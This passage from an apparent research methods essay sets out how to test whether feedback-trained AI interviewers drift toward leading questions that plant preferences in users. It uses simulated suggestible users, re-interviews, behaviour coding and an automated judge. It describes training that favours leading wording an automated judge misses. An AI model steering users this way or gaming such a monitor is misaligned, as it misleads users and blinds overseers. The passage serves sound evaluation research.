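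If ρ is 0.01 and about half of owners choose card, results will typically vary by about 5 percentage points between runs. To detect a 10-point difference between two rewards, a researcher would need about six runs for each reward, with 500 owners per run. Testing 3,000 owners on a single run for each reward would require as many people but provide much less evidence about the rewards.

### Users whose wishes are known

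With simulated users, the developer can decide what each user wants and how suggestible they are. The test could work like this:

1. Write a list of wishes for each simulated user, including some subjects on which the user has no preference.
2. Set the user's suggestibility *s*, the chance that they accept a suggestion that conflicts with the list.
3. Have each checkpoint interview the same users at several levels of *s*.
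4. Count the false records, meaning entries in the requirements document that the user's list contradicts or leaves open.

If an interviewer makes *k* wrong suggestions in an average interview, those suggestions should produce about *s* × *k* false records. Suppose the earlier checkpoint makes two wrong suggestions per interview and the later one makes five. With users who accept no suggestions (*s* = 0), any false records come from misunderstandings. At *s* = 0.2, suggestions produce an average of 0.4 false records per interview for the earlier checkpoint and 1.0 for the later one. At *s* = 0.5, the averages are 1.0 and 2.5. The later checkpoint's errors rise faster as users become more suggestible, which would be a sign of leading questions even if both checkpoints make equally few errors with users who can't be led.

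The developer can also simulate as many deferential users as the test requires. Half the simulated owners could reply "you choose" to technical questions, while the other half answer firmly. If the later checkpoint recommends answers more often to the deferential half, even on matters of taste, it may have learned to lead deferential users.

The main weakness is how the program detects suggestions in questions. If it looks for labels and phrases such as "I assume", it will miss questions that describe one option more warmly. A language model told to play a suggestible owner might react to the warmer description, but not necessarily as a real owner would.

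A test with people can use assigned goals, much as Schober and Conrad used invented situations. For a website, researchers could write a brief about an imaginary shop in which most customers pay cash, the owner wants to replace broken pots, and the colour of the header doesn't matter. Each participant would study the brief and then play the owner in an interview with a randomly assigned checkpoint.

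Researchers should take the brief away from participants before the interview starts, because someone who can look up the answer is hard to mislead, as in Pranav M R and colleagues' study with photographs. Participants will then forget some details, but random assignment should make forgetting about equally common with both checkpoints. A bonus for an accurate requirements document would give participants a reason to correct the interviewer.

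Even so, participants won't have to run the imaginary shop, so they may accept a recommendation because they don't care, or reject one because they treat the interview as a memory test. The method can show whether an interviewer records a preference about the header after a participant tries to say they have none, but it can't show how questions shape preferences that are still forming.

### Asking again

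Real owners have no brief to check their answers against, but researchers can compare those answers with what the owners say or do later. After the AI interview, a second interviewer could cover the same topics with balanced questions. The second interviewer could be a person reading a script, as long as they haven't seen the first answers.

Some answers will change between interviews whichever checkpoint asked first. In Conrad and Schober's study of homes and purchases, 11% of answers changed between two standardised interviews. A fair test therefore compares how often answers change among owners who first spoke to the earlier checkpoint and among those who first spoke to the later one. If 11% of answers change in one group and 20% in the other, the extra nine points are the evidence of leading. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 250 answers per group, each from a different owner.

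Waiting a week before the second interview should make owners less likely to repeat their answers just to seem consistent, but those who agree to it may be the owners who were happiest with the first. Even if few answers change, the interviewer may still have asked leading questions, because persuasion can last.

Corrections are easier to collect as evidence, because many products already log them. A developer could compare how often owners reverse recommended answers after seeing the website with how often they reverse answers they gave without a recommendation. The comparison should be between answers on the same subject, because owners will notice a missing cash option sooner than a refund policy that nobody has used yet. The developer could also show a random half of owners a list of everything the interviewer recorded and ask them to cross out what they didn't mean. If they cross out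 much more than other owners correct unprompted, the usual count of corrections is too low to rely on.

### Reading the transcripts

Survey researchers have studied interviewers' conduct systematically since 1968, when Charles Cannell and two colleagues published twelve codes for what interviewers and respondents do. In this method, called behaviour coding, a trained coder labels each event in an interview with a code such as "reads the question as scripted" or "asks a suggestive follow-up". A year later, tape recorders allowed Cannell and Marquis to use 47 codes. *A technique for evaluating interviewer performance* (Cannell, Lawson and Hausser, 1975) is a manual for applying the method to recorded household interviews.

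Ongena and Dijkstra's *Methods of Behavior Coding of Survey Interviews* compared 48 coding schemes. Fifteen had a code for suggestive follow-up questions, which appeared in 0% to 33% of the exchanges that coders examined. The most common codes record whether the interviewer read the question exactly as written. Those codes don't work for an AI interviewer that has no script, so researchers would need new ones, such as codes for a recommended option, a missing option, a one-sided description, or a default that applies if the user skips the question.

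Ongena and Dijkstra's advice on coders applies to comparing checkpoints. Coders who know what result the researchers expect may be biased towards finding it, so they shouldn't know which checkpoint produced a question. Coders' standards also drift over weeks of work. If they coded all the earlier checkpoint's interviews first, that drift could look like an effect of training, so the researchers should shuffle the two sets together. When two coders check each other's work, it is better for both to code the same random parts of many interviews than a few interviews in full.

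The percentage of questions on which coders agree means little when leading questions are rare. Two coders who each flag 2% of questions at random will agree on about 96% of all questions, because both leave nearly all of them unflagged. Researchers therefore often report kappa, a measure of agreement that adjusts for chance. It is 0 if coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

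#### The cleanness rating

*Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions* (Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey, 2022) contains the most detailed scheme for identifying leading questions. The scheme comes from a style of research interviewing that tries to keep the interviewer's own ideas out, and it sorts everything an interviewer says into six categories. Three are clean: stock questions built around the person's own words, exact repetitions of those words, and questions that stay within the agreed topic or the logic of what the person has said. Two are leading, one mildly and one strongly. The sixth covers remarks such as "okay" and talk about the interview itself.

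Under this scheme, a closed question need not be leading. "Is there anything else about that?" invites a yes or no but suggests nothing. Open questions can still be leading, so a developer who simply counted them would score some leading questions as good. In a textbook's model interview about anger, the interviewer asks, "What is this feeling like, that you have to let something out?" and the interviewee's reply includes "I feel like it has to come out". Cairns-Lee and colleagues rate this open question as strongly leading, because the reply is so close to the interviewer's words that nobody can be sure whose idea it was.

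The rating can distinguish between interviewers. *Clean Language Interviewing as a second-person method in the Science of Consciousness* (Nehyba and Lawley, 2020) reports a small comparison in which 92% and 96% of the questions were clean for two interviewers with three days' training, against 34% and 64% for two who had attended a four-hour workshop. In a separate check of 630 questions from ten interviews, each rated by two or three people, raters chose the same category for 76% of questions on average, with a mean kappa of 0.66. This agreement is respectable, but it fell to 50% in one interview, and the raters were experts in the method.

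A larger problem is that the rating uses the reply to separate mild from strong leading. A question that suggests an answer is mildly leading if the reply seems unaffected, and strongly leading if the reply follows the suggestion, which leaves it unclear whose idea it was. Ongena and Dijkstra warn that a code should never depend on what happens next, because the coding itself would then create part of any link researchers find between questions and answers. Suppose an assistant asks, "You'll want card payment, won't you?" If an owner who has always wanted cards says yes, the question may count as strongly leading. If the owner objects, the same question is only mildly leading. An interviewer would therefore look better with stubborn users than with agreeable ones. Researchers could avoid this by having raters judge each question without seeing the reply.

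The scheme also counts any new content as leading, even a plain list that reminds the owner about cash, so raters of AI interviewers would need to distinguish balanced lists from slanted ones.

#### An automated audit

Human raters can't read a million interviews, so developers will want a language model to check them for leading questions. *SparkMe* includes an audit of this kind, in which mR3-Qwen3-14B, a model trained to score text against written rules, applied the cleanness criteria to questions from interviews with 70 people. Half had spoken to SparkMe and half to another AI interviewer, MimiTalk. On a scale where 1 is strongly leading, 2 is mildly leading and 3 is clean, SparkMe's questions averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk's 2.973. Only two questions from SparkMe and three from MimiTalk received the lowest score.

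These averages imply that at most about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's were leading to any degree. Nehyba and Lawley reviewed 19 interviews by specialists trained to avoid leading questions, and human raters still classed 11% of what the specialists asked or said as leading. The interviews covered different subjects, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But an automated judge is probably too lenient if it finds that two AI interviewers asked leading questions less often than those specialists did.

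Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research gave a less favourable assessment after reading 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. Some noted that SparkMe could ask wordy, "highly framed" questions that might restrict what people said. The group scored SparkMe 3.75 out of 5 for letting people give their own account, against 4.20 for MimiTalk, though the difference was not statistically significant.

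The lowest-scoring questions also raise doubts about the scoring. In one, MimiTalk asked about a recent time when an AI tool had helped to solve a tricky problem, which assumes that one had. But in another, SparkMe asked whether AI had made a data scientist's expertise more valuable or reduced the need for some skills, which gives both sides, as Pew recommends. The remark before that question, which called the person's good experiences with AI "great to hear", is easier to fault. *SparkMe* describes another question with the lowest score as containing only mild guidance.

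They checked a different automated judge, which measured how well interviews covered their topics, against human ratings of individual examples. They report no such check for the leading-question audit, which they compare only with the experts' scores for whole interviews. Ivey and colleagues did check their judge against experts.

A lenient judge could still track change if it missed the same share of leading questions before and after training. That assumption is risky because training may make leading questions subtler. Suppose 10% of questions are leading before training and the judge catches 60% of them, so it reports 6%. After training, 15% are leading but the judge catches only 30%, so it reports 4.5%. The reported rate would fall even though the true rate had risen by half. Human raters should therefore check the judge's accuracy at each checkpoint.

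The average score is also a poor measure. If one clean question in fifty became strongly leading, the average on a three-point scale would fall by only 0.04. A count of flagged questions would show the change more clearly. To detect a rise in the share of flagged questions from 4% to 8%, researchers would need about 550 questions from each checkpoint, ideally each from a different interview, because questions in the same interview tend to be alike.

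Developers should keep any judge they use to detect leading questions out of the training reward. If the interviewer earns reward for passing the judge's checks, training will favour any leading wording that the judge misses.

### Warning signs in the logs

A company that trains its interviewer on live users can track some trends without rating any questions. Each trend below could mean that the interviewer is drifting towards leading or easy questions, but it could also be a good sign.

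| Trend | Possible drift | Innocent explanation | A way to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer non-answers | Suggestions turn "don't care" into a guess | The interviewer has dropped subjects that don't matter to users | Ask about the same subjects neutrally and see whether the non-answers return |
| More accepted defaults | Users defer to the label | The recommendations have improved | Remove or move the label for a random sample of users |
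| Fewer open questions | The interviewer avoids questions that take effort | The lists now cover what most users want | Ask some users an open question before they see the list, and count answers that the list lacks |

The users may have changed as well as the interviewer. If a product becomes popular with people who have never built a website, they may accept more defaults even if the questions stay the same. The developer can rule this out by giving old and new checkpoints the same opening requests and simulated users, and comparing the questions they ask.

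Tracking both non-answers and owners' corrections to the finished website can be more informative than tracking either alone. If non-answers become rarer while corrections become more common, the interviewer is probably collecting answers that owners don't mean. If both become rarer, better questions are a more likely explanation, although owners may also be checking less carefully, as people did after answering clarifying questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

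The interviewer could still be leading owners even if the figures hold steady. If it replaced the word "recommended" with a warmer description of the option it favoured, the count of accepted defaults would fall while owners kept choosing that option.

### A before-and-after study

No single method covers both faults and also shows whether they matter to real users. A study of whether training on user feedback teaches leading questions could combine the methods in this order:

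1. Train six copies of one model with a penalty for "don't care" replies, and six with a reward for recovering the user's intent that also counts unwanted additions as errors. Keep the starting model and regular checkpoints. Use the same simulated users for both rewards, and make some of them suggestible, since training can't reward a suggestion that no user accepts.
2. Publish the main measure before looking at any results. A suitable one is the share of interviews that end with at least one false record, including a preference recorded for someone who has none. Publish a second measure for subjects that the interviewer never raised.
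3. Have all thirteen models interview the same new set of simulated users at several levels of suggestibility. Compare how fast false records increase with suggestibility.
4. Draw one question from each of 550 interviews per reward and 550 with the starting model. Shuffle them, hide their source and the replies, and have two trained people rate each one. Use an automated judge on the remaining questions only if it agrees with the raters on questions from before and after training.
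5. Give people briefs about imaginary shops, take the briefs away, and randomly assign 500 people to each trained model and 1,000 to the starting model. Compare the false records and the missing subjects.
6. Pick ten questions that the raters flagged and ten that they passed. Put them to about 770 real shop owners, each of whom sees either the original or a neutral version of each question, chosen at random. If the passed questions change answers too, the raters are missing some forms of leading.
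7. Have the trained models and the starting model interview other shop owners about their own plans, again at random. A week later, have a neutral interviewer ask about the same subjects, and compare how many answers change.

The first four steps need no participants apart from the raters, so a small team could complete them and learn whether the more expensive steps are worthwhile. The fifth needs about 7,000 people, which is many for an academic study but few for a company with a popular product.

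If the penalty for "don't care" replies teaches leading questions, models trained with it should produce more false records than the starting model, and the gap should widen as users become more suggestible. Models rewarded for recovering intent should produce no more false records than the starting model. If both groups get worse, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the simulated users, than the reward. If raters flag more questions after training but people's answers don't shift in the fifth, sixth or seventh step, the wording has changed without measurably affecting what the interviewer records.
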